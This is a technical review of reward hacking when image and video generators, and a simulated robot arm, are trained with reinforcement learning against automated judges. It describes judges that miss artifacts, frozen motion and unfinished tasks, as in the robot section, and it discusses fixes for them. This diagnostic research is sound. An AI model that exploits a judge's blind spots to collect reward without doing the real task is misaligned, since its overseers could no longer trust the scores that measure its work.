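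In one example, a clean image and a defective one were scored against a prompt asking for rubber-soled shoes and a wooden chair. The detector gave both images 0.4, and the fine-tuned VLM gave both 1.0. HPS scored the defective image higher, at 0.336 versus 0.329. GRPO can turn even that gap of 0.007 into a full-sized update.

### Adding a reward for artifacts

To fill this gap, Hong and colleagues built ArtifactReward from Qwen2.5-VL-7B without changing the model's weights. They started with a simple prompt about unrealistic artifacts and tested it on about 200 labelled images. An automatic procedure then examined the errors, rewrote the prompt and kept the versions that worked best. One resulting prompt instructs the model to look for irregular lighting, badly placed objects and blending errors, and to ignore deliberate artistic styles.

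The reward comes from the probabilities the model gives to answering "yes" (there are artifacts) and "no":

$$R = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\log p_{\text{yes}} - \log p_{\text{no}}}} = \frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}} + p_{\text{no}}}$$

If "yes" has a probability of 0.2 and "no" has 0.6, the image gets a score of 0.75. For the shoes and chair, the clean image got 0.75 and the defective one got 0.27.

ArtifactReward scored the clean image higher in 161 of the 202 pairs and tied on two, for an accuracy of 0.80. Its accuracy may be lower on new images, because the paper doesn't describe a separate test set and the prompt search may have used some of the same pictures. The result still suggests that a small VLM from early 2025 could detect many of these defects when asked about them, and that VLM judges missed them partly because of the question they were asked.

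Adding ArtifactReward to any of the four rewards raised realism. The table gives scores from WISE, a benchmark in which GPT-4o rates the images.

| Training reward | 1B model | 1B with ArtifactReward | 7B model | 7B with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | – | 0.55 | – |
| HPS | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Detector | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| Fine-tuned VLM | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
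| HPS and detector | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.65 |

By GPT-4o's ratings, all four original rewards had already made the smaller model more realistic. The larger model lost realism only when trained with HPS or the detector alone. These ratings are hard to reconcile with the paper's account of rewards that sacrifice realism, unless GPT-4o missed some of the damage.

A VLM scored the realism gains that Hong and colleagues report, and fine-tuned models scored the paper's other two benchmarks, so no human rating confirms any of the gains. GPT-4o was also an old judge by January 2026. The gains are probably real to some extent, since several judges built in different ways agree. On EvalAlign, the smaller model's faithfulness rose to between 0.88 and 0.93 with ArtifactReward. But the higher realism scores don't show how many defects, such as bent rackets, disappeared, because Hong and colleagues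 credit the improvement to less saturated colour as well as fewer distortions. The aesthetic score fell in most of the comparisons, from 0.61 to 0.55 for the smaller model trained on HPS.

### Is noise mistaken for texture?

Sometimes the training method damages the images that the judge scores. Many current generators start from pure noise and remove it step by step, with no randomness after the start. *Flow-GRPO* (2025) adapted GRPO to these generators by adding fresh noise at every step, because GRPO needs varied samples and a way to calculate how likely each one was.

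Liu and colleagues write in their GRPO survey that judges may mistake the leftover noise for a good feature such as "texture detail", and that this leads to reward hacking. They credit the finding to Wang and Yu (2025), in *Coefficients-Preserving Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Flow Matching*, but Wang and Yu found that the noise makes rewards and rankings inaccurate, not that judges mistake it for texture.

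Wang and Yu trace the problem to a mismatch between the noise added at each step and the noise removed. Let t be the noise level, which falls from 1 to 0, let Δt be the size of a step, and let σ be the strength of the fresh noise. After a step the level should be t − Δt, but it is actually

$$\sqrt{(t-\Delta t)^2 + \frac{(\sigma \Delta t)^2}{t} + \left(\frac{\sigma^2 \Delta t}{2t}\right)^2}$$

The two extra terms are never negative, so the image always keeps too much noise. With ten equal steps and Flow-GRPO's usual noise setting of 0.7, the formula gives a final noise level of about 0.08 instead of 0. The judge would then score visibly grainy images, although the finished generator runs without added noise and produces clean ones.

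A new sampler removes exactly as much old noise as it adds. With PickScore as the reward, it raised the final score of the generator FLUX.1-dev from 23.90 to 24.25. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) also found that the noise makes rewards less informative, because reward models usually learn from clean images.

The idea about texture probably comes from a separate observation in Wang and Yu's appendix that training on PickScore tends to add texture to images, often too much. They say this can be seen as a way to "hack" the reward. It also happened with their noise-free sampler, so leftover noise can't be the only cause. Cleaner samples were easier for the judge to assess and helped training raise the score, but Wang and Yu admit that a higher score doesn't necessarily mean better images. *DenseGRPO* (2026) raises a similar concern that more accurate rewards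 for individual steps may make a generator overfit the judge.

The closest direct evidence on whether judges mistake grain for texture comes from *Rethinking Test Time Scaling for Flow-Matching Generative Models* (2025). It reports that ordinary reward models are strongly biased towards fine detail when they score estimates of unfinished images. However, the images they favour tend to be simple and cartoonish with strong edges, which is a different problem. A researcher could settle the question by adding grain to finished images and checking whether their scores rise or only become less reliable.

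### Perception, taste and the optimiser

Oversaturated colour is mainly a problem of taste. A judge that rewards vivid images detects the colour but scores it more highly than people do. *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists such biases in popular rewards. HPSv2 gives higher scores to reddish tones, PickScore to purple images and ImageReward to overexposed ones. The human preferences behind these rewards are also inconsistent. Annotators agreed only 65.7% of the time on ImageReward's test set and 59.7% on the HPSv2 dataset.

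Shen and colleagues also had people rate the results of training FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2.1 with a version of GRPO. Training raised the model's HPS score from 0.289 to 0.297, but the share of images that annotators rated "excellent" fell from 8.2% to 5.3% for realism and from 9.8% to 8.5% for aesthetics. These human ratings confirm reward hacking, although the realism rating combines artifacts with general appearance.

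They then changed how the same judge produced its reward. HPS compares an encoding of the image, f(x), with an encoding of the prompt. Shen and colleagues scored each image against two versions of the prompt, one with a wanted quality added (such as "realistic") and one with an unwanted quality, and subtracted:

$$r = f(x)^{\top}(C_{\text{wanted}} - C_{\text{unwanted}})$$

The reward compares two scores, and a general bias toward red raises both, so much of it cancels out. With this reward, 38.9% of images were rated excellent for realism, compared with 5.9% when the same training method used the ordinary score. Both cases used the same image encoder, so most of the difference can't be due to perception, and the encoder must already have held useful information about realism that the ordinary score didn't use.

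The optimiser also matters a great deal. *Flow-GRPO* trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with and without a KL penalty and measured image quality with DeQA:

| Training, May 2025 | Score on the rewarded task | DeQA quality |
|---|---|---|
| Before training, object task | 0.63 | 4.07 |
| Detector reward, no penalty | 0.95 | 2.77 |
| Detector reward, with penalty | 0.95 | 4.01 |
| Before training, text task | 0.59 | 4.07 |
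| Text-reading reward, no penalty | 0.93 | 3.66 |
| Text-reading reward, with penalty | 0.92 | 4.06 |

With the detector, the penalty prevented nearly all of the measured loss of quality without lowering the reward. This differs from Gao and colleagues' finding for language models, where a KL penalty had little effect beyond that of stopping training early. The judge still contributed to the damage, because it gave the degraded images full credit. DeQA performed at chance on Hong and colleagues' pairs, so the recovery in its score doesn't show that objects were better formed.

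People notice differences between optimisers too. In *Designing Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2026), eight evaluators compared images from three methods that all used PickScore, without knowing which method made each image. They preferred the paper's own method 51.4% of the time and the other two 29.4% and 19.2%. The comparison left out the untrained generator, so it doesn't show whether any of the methods made the images worse.

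Changing the judge can also reduce reward hacking. *HPSv3* (2025) reports less of it with its newer preference model than with HPSv2, PickScore or ImageReward under the same training method, though this rests on its developers' own comparison of images. Older preference models may also be a poor match for newer generators. *CAST* (2026) used PickScore to score 307,772 images from four strong generators and found that the scores' standard deviation was less than 5% of their average, compared with 18 to 23% for a benchmark that checks each part of the prompt. These percentages depend on where each scale's zero is, so they are only rough evidence that PickScore can do little more to improve these generators.

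Of the kinds of damage, malformed objects are the most plausibly caused by judges missing defects. Taste is an unlikely explanation, since few people would want a bent racket in a realistic picture. The optimiser can make such defects more common, but a KL penalty would not remove them, because it only keeps the generator near its starting point, and Janus-Pro already produced malformed objects before training. Removing them requires a score that drops when they appear. ArtifactReward's success suggests that VLM judges could often provide such a score if asked the right question.

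## Video generators trained against judges that miss defects

Many rewards for video come from judges built for still images. The average of such a judge's scores over a clip's frames does not depend on their order, and it often rises when things move less.

In their survey of video post-training, Li, Gu and colleagues point out two other difficulties: small errors in single frames can build up over a long clip, and there is a trade-off between stability and expressive motion. Most current generators also compress several frames into one step of an internal representation, which makes fine timing harder to correct after the initial training.

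### Clips that stop moving

*LongCat-Video Technical Report* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2025) describes an open video generator with 13.6 billion parameters, released in October 2025. One of the generator's training rewards is the average score of all frames under HPSv3, a preference model for still images, with the fixed prompt "A high-quality image". When the team trained on HPSv3 alone, the clips became more static.

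A second reward also uses HPSv3, this time with the video's caption, and counts only the best-scoring 30% of frames. This avoids penalizing clips whose content changes partway through, but the other 70% of frames can get worse without lowering this reward.

To counteract the stillness, the team added a motion reward based on VideoAlign, a VLM-based judge with separate scores for visual quality, motion quality and match to the text. The motion score favoured particular colours, so the team trained it on grayscale video and had it score only grayscale video. Removing colour improved the judge, whose problem here was bias rather than a failure to see. The grayscale version also began to overfit later in its training.

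The team also changed how GRPO scales the scores. Instead of dividing by each group's own standard deviation, LongCat-Video's version divides by the largest standard deviation of any group in the batch:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma_{\max}}$$

If one group's scores have a standard deviation of 0.01 and another's have a standard deviation of 0.10, the first group's advantages shrink to about a tenth of their usual size. This weakens the slight preference for stillness in the earlier dancer example, although the update still points the wrong way. A judge with a strong wrong preference produces a large spread in scores, so it keeps its full influence.

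The evidence that HPSv3 caused the stillness consists of example clips. Averaging makes the reward independent of frame order, but the team did not test why stiller clips scored higher. People rated only the finished generator. When it animated a given image, they scored it higher than three competitors for visual quality (3.27 out of 5) but lower than them for motion (3.59). A remaining bias towards appearance is one of many possible causes. *Scaling Mixture-of-Experts Video Pretraining for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) follows the same HPSv3 design but has six separate rewards, including one for the amount of motion.

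In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models via Velocity Matching*, Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how much motion such rewards can remove. They trained the small open generator Wan2.1-T2V-1.3B on three mixtures of rewards. Dynamic degree is the percentage of clips that VBench counts as moving.

| Training reward, August 2026 | Dynamic degree | VBench overall |
|---|---|---|
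| None | 54.17 | 76.02 |
| VideoAlign | 2.78 | 71.04 |
| VideoAlign, with HPSv3 replacing its visual-quality score | 5.56 | 80.39 |
| The same, plus a reward for motion | 75.00 | 84.13 |

The third row would mislead a developer most, because the overall score rose by more than four points while nearly every clip stopped moving. The clips stopped moving even though the reward included VideoAlign's motion-quality score.

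The added motion reward uses optical flow, an estimate of how far each part of the picture moves between frames. VBench also measures dynamic degree with optical flow, so some of the rise to 75.00 comes from training on something close to the test. These figures, all from automated measures, show that training on VideoAlign's reward led to stillness, but not how VideoAlign scores videos when motion disappears.

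### What judges register when motion disappears

Li, Gao and colleagues tested that directly in *Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing* (November 2026). In video editing, an instruction to change someone's coat should not make the person stop walking. From each edited clip, they made three degraded copies of the same length. "Hold-2" keeps every second frame and shows it twice, "hold-4" keeps every fourth frame and shows it four times, and the frozen copy repeats the first frame throughout. In the hold-2 and hold-4 copies, people and objects still travel about as far, but in jumps.

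They scored 120 clips from eight editing models. The last column gives the share of cases in which a degraded copy scored highest. Since three of the four candidates are degraded, a judge that picked at random would reach 75%.

| Judge, November 2026 | Original | Hold-2 | Hold-4 | Frozen | Degraded copy ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO similarity between frames | 0.869 | 0.919 | 0.950 | 1.000 | 100% |
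| VideoScore-v1.1 | 3.378 | 3.357 | 3.357 | 3.392 | 80% |
| VideoReward, overall | −1.54 | −1.38 | −1.43 | −1.51 | 76% |
| VideoReward, motion quality | −0.65 | −0.33 | −0.33 | −0.13 | 98% |
| VideoReward, match to text | −0.17 | −0.49 | −0.51 | −0.76 | 22% |

VideoReward is the model behind VideoAlign's scores, so the fourth row probably explains much of the stillness that Choi and colleagues found. VideoReward's motion-quality score rises when the motion gets worse and nothing else changes, which is an inversion. Its text score falls sharply even for hold-2, so the model does detect the change. *Diffusion-DRF* (2026) suggests this may happen because fine-tuning a general model to output a single score weakens its understanding of video and leaves it relying on superficial cues.

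The 80% and 76% for the two overall scores are close to what random choice would give. This is evidence that motion doesn't affect the scores, but hardly any evidence that stillness raises them.

Twenty-five human raters cast 500 votes on pairs of clips. They preferred the original to hold-2 in 96% of votes and to hold-4 in 98%. VideoReward's motion-quality score agreed with the majority on only 20% of the hold-2 pairs and 10% of the hold-4 pairs.

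Claude Opus 4.8, a general VLM, did somewhat better. Rating a different set of edits from 1 to 7, it gave the originals 5.29 and the frozen copies 3.71. It penalised a complete freeze but missed the stutter in hold-2 and hold-4, which it rated 5.38 and 5.29.

The best evidence of a perceptual gap comes from another judge, a reward model that Li, Gao and colleagues had built on Qwen3-VL-32B. A simple classifier they trained on the model's internal features separated originals from frozen copies with 96.2% accuracy, but its accuracy was only 52.9%, about chance, for both hold-2 and hold-4. Further training the judge on such pairs left its detection of hold-2 at 47%. Detection reached 100% when they also gave the judge the differences between successive frames.

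Li, Gao and colleagues caution that a more powerful classifier might have found something in the features. Frame sampling could also cause this kind of failure, regardless of the encoder. A judge that receives every twelfth frame, starting with the first, gets the same pictures from the original, hold-2 and hold-4 versions. Here, though, the features of originals and hold-2 copies differed slightly on average, so at least some of the input must have changed.

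They then trained two generators on several rewards and measured the change in motion:

| Reward, November 2026 | UniVideo | CogVideoX-2b |
|---|---|---|
| Composite of prompt match, source preservation and consistency | −61% | +19% |
| VideoScore | −21% | −42% |
| RAFT optical flow | −35% | −88% |
| Their judge with frame differences | +1% | +9% |

Training with the composite reward improved UniVideo's measured match to the prompt but reduced its motion. The same reward increased motion in CogVideoX-2b, so a judge's bias alone doesn't determine the outcome. The samples are very small, with only eight source videos behind the CogVideoX-2b figures. The UniVideo result held on every source, and its reported significance level of 0.016 is what six sources would give. The raters judged only the constructed copies, so no human ratings confirm the damage in the trained generators.

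A generator can also start producing clips unlike those its judge learned from. In *CoRe*, Su, Han and colleagues (2026) studied a judge that scores the generator's internal code directly, which saves the computation needed to turn it into pictures. In September 2026 they trained Wan2.1-T2V-1.3B against a fixed judge of this kind. Over 1,000 steps, the reward rose from 0.636 to 0.742, while dynamic degree fell from 68.06 to 27.78 and VBench's imaging quality fell from 67.91 to 64.23. Without a term that kept the generator close to real video, the clips blurred by about step 15 and collapsed by step 100.

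Su and colleagues attribute this to drift. The generated clips clustered in a region of the judge's features where real videos were scarce and scores were high. But the judge already scored generated clips above real ones before training began, by 0.666 to 0.551, so drift can't have caused all of the bias. The measurements are automatic and don't show whether the judge could have detected the lost motion in more familiar clips. In *FewStepRL* (2026), too, the method that raised a video reward by 1.39 points harmed results on held-out tests more than methods with smaller gains did.

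### Combined rewards and shrinking differences

Li, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Signals in Video GRPO*, describe two problems with adding rewards together. In the first, the generator raises one score at the expense of another. A motion reward, for instance, can favour flicker or a shaking camera. When they trained Wan2.1-T2V-1.3B on all three VideoAlign scores with DanceGRPO, a version of GRPO for images and video, the text score rose from −1.91 to −1.17 and the motion score from 0.291 to 0.302, but the visual quality score fell from 3.45 to 3.41.

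*Helios* (2026) reports a more severe case. Its developers used VideoAlign's motion-quality score to weight the training of a long-video generator, whose videos then flickered badly and received lower semantic and aesthetic scores. They dropped reinforcement learning altogether. In the experiment by Choi and colleagues, the same family of scores was associated with stillness, so the training method evidently affects which fault appears.

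The second problem is that scores within a group move closer together as training continues, so random errors in the judge can decide which clip GRPO reinforces. Li, Liang and colleagues found that replacing VideoAlign with the larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B delayed this but did not stop it.

Their remedy, TaRoS, recalculates the weight of each reward for every group of clips:

$$g_j = h(\bar r_j - \tau_j) + \beta\,[S(r_j) - S(r_{j+1})], \qquad w_j = \frac{e^{g_j}}{\sum_k e^{g_k}}$$

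The first term gives more weight to a reward whose average in the group, $\bar r_j$, exceeds a threshold $\tau_j$. The second compares how well successive rewards separate the clips. S is 0 when all clips score the same and 1 when only one clip has a nonzero score.

The formula may have less effect than intended, giving a result close to a plain average. For four scores between 0.70 and 0.82, S is below 0.01, so the second term almost vanishes. If h is an ordinary sigmoid, as the paper proposes, and three rewards run from 0 to 1 with thresholds of 0.75, the first term keeps each weight between about 28% and 39%.

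The measured gains, from November 2025, are small as well:

| Judge used as reward | VBench total, DanceGRPO | VBench total, TaRoS |
|---|---|---|
| VideoAlign | 79.46 | 79.84 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 79.72 | 80.56 |

The untrained generator scored 79.58. In a separate study, 65 people each compared 20 pairs of videos. They rated the TaRoS version's visual quality above the untrained generator's in 51.8% of answers and below it in 16.9%. For motion, the figures were 47.6% and 18.9%. This is good evidence that training with TaRoS helped, but the raters did not compare it with DanceGRPO, so the benefit may not be specific to TaRoS.

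Scores may converge because the judge can't tell the clips apart or because training has made the clips more alike, so none of this shows that the judge missed a defect. Asking people to rank the clips in a group with nearly equal scores would distinguish between the two explanations.

Li, Liang and colleagues also scored 2,000 real videos grouped by subject. VideoAlign's scores had a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation as a percentage of the average) of up to 55.84%, compared with 3.4% for Qwen2.5-VL-72B. The researchers take the lower figure as a sign of less bias towards particular content, but a judge that gave almost every video the same score would also get a low figure.

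### Labels, ties and shortcuts

If judges learn the wrong preferences, better training data may help. In *SoliReward*, Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025) attribute poor ranking to noisy labels, and judges' reliance on superficial shortcuts mainly to the loss, the quantity that the judge's training minimises. Liu and colleagues' GRPO survey combines the two problems, describing SoliReward as a response to noisy labels that teach judges the shortcuts.

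Preference labels are noisy when annotators have to choose between two clips of similar quality. Lian and colleagues had annotators pass or fail one clip at a time for physical plausibility, deformed subjects or match to the prompt. In a test with five annotators, raw agreement was 77% for single clips and 55% for comparisons. Corrected for chance, agreement was 0.49 for single clips, which is still only moderate, and 0.35 for comparisons. The researchers labelled 250,000 training videos this way, then paired clips that passed with clips that failed, even when the two came from different prompts.

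The usual loss for such a pair is −log σ(Δ), where Δ is the winner's score minus the loser's and σ is the sigmoid function. It pushes good clips above bad ones but puts no limit on differences among the good ones. If some of them share an irrelevant feature, the judge can give them very high scores without any penalty, and a generator can then learn to produce that feature. Lian and colleagues therefore added pairs of passing clips, with a loss that treats them as tied:

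$$L_{\text{tie}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(\Delta) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

This is smallest when the scores are equal, at 0.69, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2 and to 2.02 when they differ by 4.

They also changed the judge, which is built on InternVL3, to base its score on information from several layers of the model, with the aim of combining fine visual detail with overall meaning. On clips from unfamiliar generators, this raised accuracy for physics and deformity to 80.1%, compared with 78.7% when reading only the last token. The gain was much larger for judging how well clips matched the prompt, because simpler designs, including the one in the reward model RewardDance, gave many clips identical scores.

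HunyuanVideo was then trained against different judges. Accuracy refers to how accurately each judge assesses physics and deformity. Human fidelity is an automatic VBench-2.0 measure of how well a generator depicts people.

| Judge used as reward, December 2025 | Judge's accuracy | Human fidelity after training | VideoAlign motion quality after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.843 | −0.098 |
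| VideoAlign motion quality | 54.4% | 0.870 | 0.161 |
| SoliReward, usual loss | 77.6% | 0.869 | 0.172 |
| SoliReward, with ties | 78.3% | 0.900 | 0.330 |

With the usual loss, SoliReward's judge was far more accurate than VideoAlign but trained the generator no better. Adding the tied pairs raised the judge's accuracy by less than a point but accounted for the whole advantage in human fidelity. Reward hacking can't fully explain VideoAlign's weaker result, because the generator trained on VideoAlign's motion score ended up lower on that score than the generator trained on SoliReward.

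VideoAlign's 54.4% is near chance, so this study comes closer than most to showing that a reward model missed the defects. But VideoAlign reached 71.6% on clips from other generators, and a score doesn't show whether the model missed a deformity or gave it no weight. Lian and colleagues report no human ratings of the trained generators in these comparisons.

SoliReward's tied pairs also conflict with TaRoS's aim of keeping the scores in a group apart. Once nearly all of a generator's clips pass, SoliReward's judge should score them nearly the same. Standard GRPO would then enlarge the small differences that remain, while LongCat-Video's scaling would shrink them.

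### A robot that never finishes the job

In robotics, the video can be a recording of an agent's actions, and the reward trains the agent. In a simulator, researchers can compare the reward with whether the task actually succeeded throughout training.

In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (June 2026), Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues trained a simulated arm to fit a nut onto a peg, using Qwen3-VL-8B to watch each attempt and judge whether it had succeeded. As training went on, the arm earned more reward, but its true success rate stayed at zero in all five runs. The judge often reported success too early, for example when the arm had only picked up the nut, and the arm learned to collect rewards without finishing the task.

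This is firmer proof of reward hacking than any of the generator studies, but it doesn't prove that the judge could not see the unfinished assembly. Gumbsch and colleagues obtained much better rewards by changing only the wording of the task. They gave a second VLM three demonstrations and the judge's mistakes on them, and it rewrote the instruction over up to 100 rounds. The new instructions described the objects and stated visible conditions for success.

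On a task in which the arm moves a can, the judge accepted 26.1% of the unfinished clips and 100% of the finished ones with the original instruction. With the new instruction, it accepted none of the unfinished clips and 68.8% of the finished ones. The model and the clips were the same, so the judge must already have been able to tell many finished clips from unfinished ones. These figures come from the demonstrations used to choose the new instruction, but the arm also learned the task better with the new reward.

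Youden's J, which weights both errors equally, fell from 0.74 to 0.69. In training, however, the agent can exploit a false success, while a missed success mostly slows it down. On a real robot putting a lid on a pot, the rewritten instruction raised the success rate by about 20 percentage points after 100 attempts, matching the rate achieved with a hand-made success check.

### Human ratings during training

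A video generator has no simulator to check its clips against, so the equivalent test needs people to rate clips from several stages of training. LongCat-Video's run produced 128,000 clips (four for each of 64 prompts at each of 500 steps). At about six seconds each, watching them all once would take some 220 hours. A sample from each stage would be enough to reveal a large decline, but the LongCat team and Li, Liang and colleagues report human ratings only for finished generators, and Choi and Su and their colleagues relied on automatic metrics.

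In *Training and Benchmarking Code Generation for Physics-Inspired Animations* (2026), a language model writes code that draws an animation, and three vision-language models (VLMs) judge the resulting video by voting on 4 to 12 specific questions per scene. The researchers used different VLMs for training and testing. They also collected human ratings across training stages and found no clear sign of reward hacking. For the 32-billion-parameter model, people and the VLMs agreed on 86.9% of judgements at the reinforcement-learning stage.

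The result is encouraging for judges that answer specific questions, but it may not apply to ordinary video generators. Code that draws a ball redraws the same ball in every frame, so it is less likely to produce the melting hands and flicker that judges miss. The VLMs could also reach 86.9% overall agreement while always missing one particular defect.

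## Ways to make a judge see more, and what they achieve

A developer whose judge misses a defect can retrain the judge, send it different frames, ask it a different question or change how the generator's training uses its score. Retraining is the most direct fix, but its results are easy to overrate because a judge can catch more defects simply by rejecting more clips.

### Training on physical errors

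Motamed, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TRAVL*, trained two older open VLMs, Video-ChatGPT and LLaVA-NeXT, to judge whether the events in a video are physically possible. Because most VLMs encode frames separately, TRAVL adds one attention layer that links patches within a frame and another that links them across frames. The second layer connects only patches that lie on the same path, according to tracking software. The new features of patch i are

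$$y_i = \sum_{j\,:\,M_{ij}=1} \operatorname{softmax}\left(\frac{q_i^{\top}k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right) v_j$$

Here M is 1 for patches on the same path, v is the content of a patch, and the softmax sets how much each linked patch contributes. A patch on a rolling ball therefore receives information from the ball's earlier and later positions. The vision encoder stays fixed, so this training can't restore detail that it has lost.

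The training set contains 1,521 generated clips with physical errors and 1,961 real clips. For testing, Motamed and colleagues built ImplausiBench, which pairs 150 real videos with 150 generated ones that start from the same frame and contain a clear violation. They also tested whether models could guess the multiple-choice answers from the wording alone. Without the video, GPT-4o chose correctly about 22% of the time, against 14% for random guessing. On Impossible Videos, an older benchmark, it scored 51% without the video, against 20% for random guessing.

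| LLaVA-NeXT, October 2025 | Impossible clips rejected | Real clips accepted | Youden's J | Impossible clips explained correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.0% | 98.7% | 0.09 | 3.3% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data | 83.3% | 45.3% | 0.29 | 34.0% |
| With TRAVL's added layers | 84.0% | 57.3% | 0.41 | 52.7% |

Ordinary fine-tuning accounted for nearly all the extra rejections, but it also made the model reject more than half of the real videos. The added layers barely changed the rejection rate, but human checkers found that the model explained many more of the errors correctly with them. It still rejected roughly three in ten of the impossible clips without correctly identifying what was wrong.

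In both the benchmark and the training set, every impossible clip is generated and every possible clip is real. A judge could therefore do well just by recognising generated video. Such a judge would be useless as a reward, because every clip in a GRPO group is generated. The model's correct explanations show that it learned more than how to recognise generated video. A fairer test would include generated clips with no physical error, but Motamed and colleagues discarded those. Three of the generators, Pika, Runway and Kling, supplied clips for both training and testing.

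Gemini 2.5 Pro, now an old model and not trained for this task, correctly explained only 41.3% of the impossible clips, but it was right about every real one. TRAVL's version of LLaVA-NeXT was right about 47.3% of the real clips.

### Disturbed copies

Collecting clips with known errors is slow work. Cao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *VQAThinker*, made defective videos automatically by shuffling, reversing, jittering, repeating or dropping the frames of ordinary ones. They used GRPO to train InternVL3-8B to rate 28,056 user-uploaded videos. The judge writes four ratings per video, and each rating s earns a reward for being close to the human score g:

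$$R = 0.8\,e^{-2(s-g)^2}$$

A rating half a point off earns a reward of 0.49, and one a full point off earns 0.11. The judge gets a bonus of 0.3 if its average reward on the original is above 0.5 and at least as high as on the disturbed copy. A second bonus works the same way for ranking pairs of videos.

As printed, this bonus should have no effect, because all four ratings of a video receive it and it cancels out under GRPO, as uniform leniency does. The condition also looks wrong. If the human score of the original is used for both versions, a judge that rates the shuffled copy far too high can earn the first bonus as easily as one that rates it too low. The released code may differ on either point.

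The measured gains are small. Adding the bonus raised the average rank correlation with people's judgments from 0.849 to 0.855 on familiar kinds of video and from 0.638 to 0.662 on unfamiliar ones. On a dataset about frame rates, where sensitivity to timing should matter most, the correlation rose from 0.501 to 0.528, about the same as the average gain on unfamiliar video. A separate motion encoder, which Cao and colleagues added before the bonus, helped at least as much, raising the correlation on that dataset from 0.457 to 0.501.

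The trained judge also scored 83.5% on a test of whether videos contain temporal distortions, compared with 68.0% for the original InternVL3. But a judge that always gave the more common answer would probably score higher, at about 87%. Two other models each scored exactly 13.09%, which suggests that they gave the less common answer almost every time.

The judge received only six frames per video in training and twelve in testing. The training videos last 5 to 12 seconds, so their frames were about one or two seconds apart, too far to show flicker. The test videos were also mostly ordinary footage with flaws such as blur and compression, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the judge detects morphing faces or vanishing objects. Similarly, in the video-editing study by Li, Gao and colleagues, training on degraded copies did not teach the judge to detect mild stutter until it also received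 the differences between frames.

### Labels for each artifact, and better frames

A judge can't tell from a single quality score which part of a video people disliked. Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Artifact-Aware Evaluation for High-Quality Video Generation*, had people label 80,000 generated videos for ten kinds of artifact affecting appearance, motion or the camera. They turned the labels into yes/no questions, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to answer them, and called the result DVAR.

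They also changed which frames the judge receives. Their software measures movement with optical flow, finds the three strongest peaks in movement and takes a short run of frames around each. With a limit of ten frames, it can take three neighbouring frames per peak and use the remaining one to fill a gap. Neighbouring frames can reveal a sudden jump that evenly spaced frames would miss.

| Accuracy, January 2026 | Appearance | Camera | Motion | All |
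|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, evenly spaced frames | 66.8% | 62.5% | 72.1% | 67.2% |
| DVAR, random frames | 75.2% | 70.1% | 69.2% | 71.4% |
| DVAR, evenly spaced frames | 84.9% | 78.5% | 76.7% | 80.0% |
| DVAR, frames around movement | 87.6% | 83.8% | 81.9% | 84.4% |

Choosing frames around movement instead of at even intervals added 4.4 points, while increasing the model from 3 to 7 billion parameters added only 1.7. Training did not change the vision encoder, so the encoder's output must already have contained much of the evidence that DVAR learned to use.

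Plain accuracy can look high when defects are rare, and Zhu and colleagues don't report how common each artifact is or how many of the errors are missed artifacts and how many are false alarms. All the videos come from three open generators, and the researchers report no tests on videos from other generators. RoboJudge's trained judge lost most of its advantage on unfamiliar videos, so DVAR might too.

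Motion is still the weakest category, even with the improved sampling. The method may also miss a defect in a part of the clip with little movement, such as a cup disappearing from a shelf, because the defect can fall outside the selected frames. A generator trained against this judge could in principle learn to keep its errors away from the peaks of movement, though nobody has tested this.

### Questions about the scene

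Changing the question takes less work than retraining the judge, and ArtifactReward had already shown how much a better prompt can help with still images. *PhyMetric*, from October 2026, provides eight yes/no questions for each of 1,115 physical scenes. For a tomato being sliced, the questions include whether the knife touches the tomato and whether the tomato separates after the cut. The judge receives frames from around the time each event should happen, along with a "physical prior", a short text giving the relevant physical law, the expected sequence of events and common errors.

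The questions have fixed answers, four "yes" and four "no", which describe what a correct video would show. In the table, accuracy means agreement with those answers, and the last column compares scores with people's answers for 100 scenes.

| Judge, October 2026 | Question | Physical prior | Accuracy | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | Specific | Yes | 74.9% | 0.201 |
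| Qwen3.5-9B | Specific | No | 72.8% | 0.165 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | General | No | 48.1% | 0.192 |
| GPT-5.4 | Specific | Yes | 72.3% | 0.250 |
| GPT-5.4 | Specific | No | 73.9% | 0.216 |
| GPT-5.4 | General | No | 49.3% | 0.121 |

The scoring would produce the fall to about 50% with any judge, so the fall doesn't support the paper's conclusion that specific questions are necessary. In the general condition, the judge answers the same question about the whole video eight times. Whether it answers "yes" or "no" every time, it matches four of the eight fixed answers, so even a perfect judge would score about 50%.

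Accuracy also depends on both the judge's skill and the generator's. In one example, a generated apple hovers below its branch when it should fall. Asked whether the apple speeds up, the judge correctly answers "no", but PhyMetric marks the answer wrong because a correct video would show the apple speeding up. This makes sense as a score for the generator, but not for the judge. A judge that ignored the video and answered from general knowledge of physics could get nearly full marks.

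The correlations with people are a better guide, and they are low. With 100 scenes, each is uncertain by about 0.1 either way, so the table can't establish that specific questions help. For the third judge, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the paper gives two values for the same condition, 0.215 and 0.015. There is stronger evidence for specific questions in *PhysicsLENS*, where naming the possible errors helped most of the judges.

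The evaluation could be circular if one model wrote the prior and then judged the video by it. To check, PhyMetric had four language models write priors and gave each version to all three judges. GPT-5.4 wrote none of them, yet its correlation with human judgments rose from 0.216 without a prior to between 0.250 and 0.293 with one. Qwen3.5-9B reached 0.201 with its own prior and 0.209 to 0.251 with the other models' priors. There is no sign that judges benefit from having written the prior themselves.

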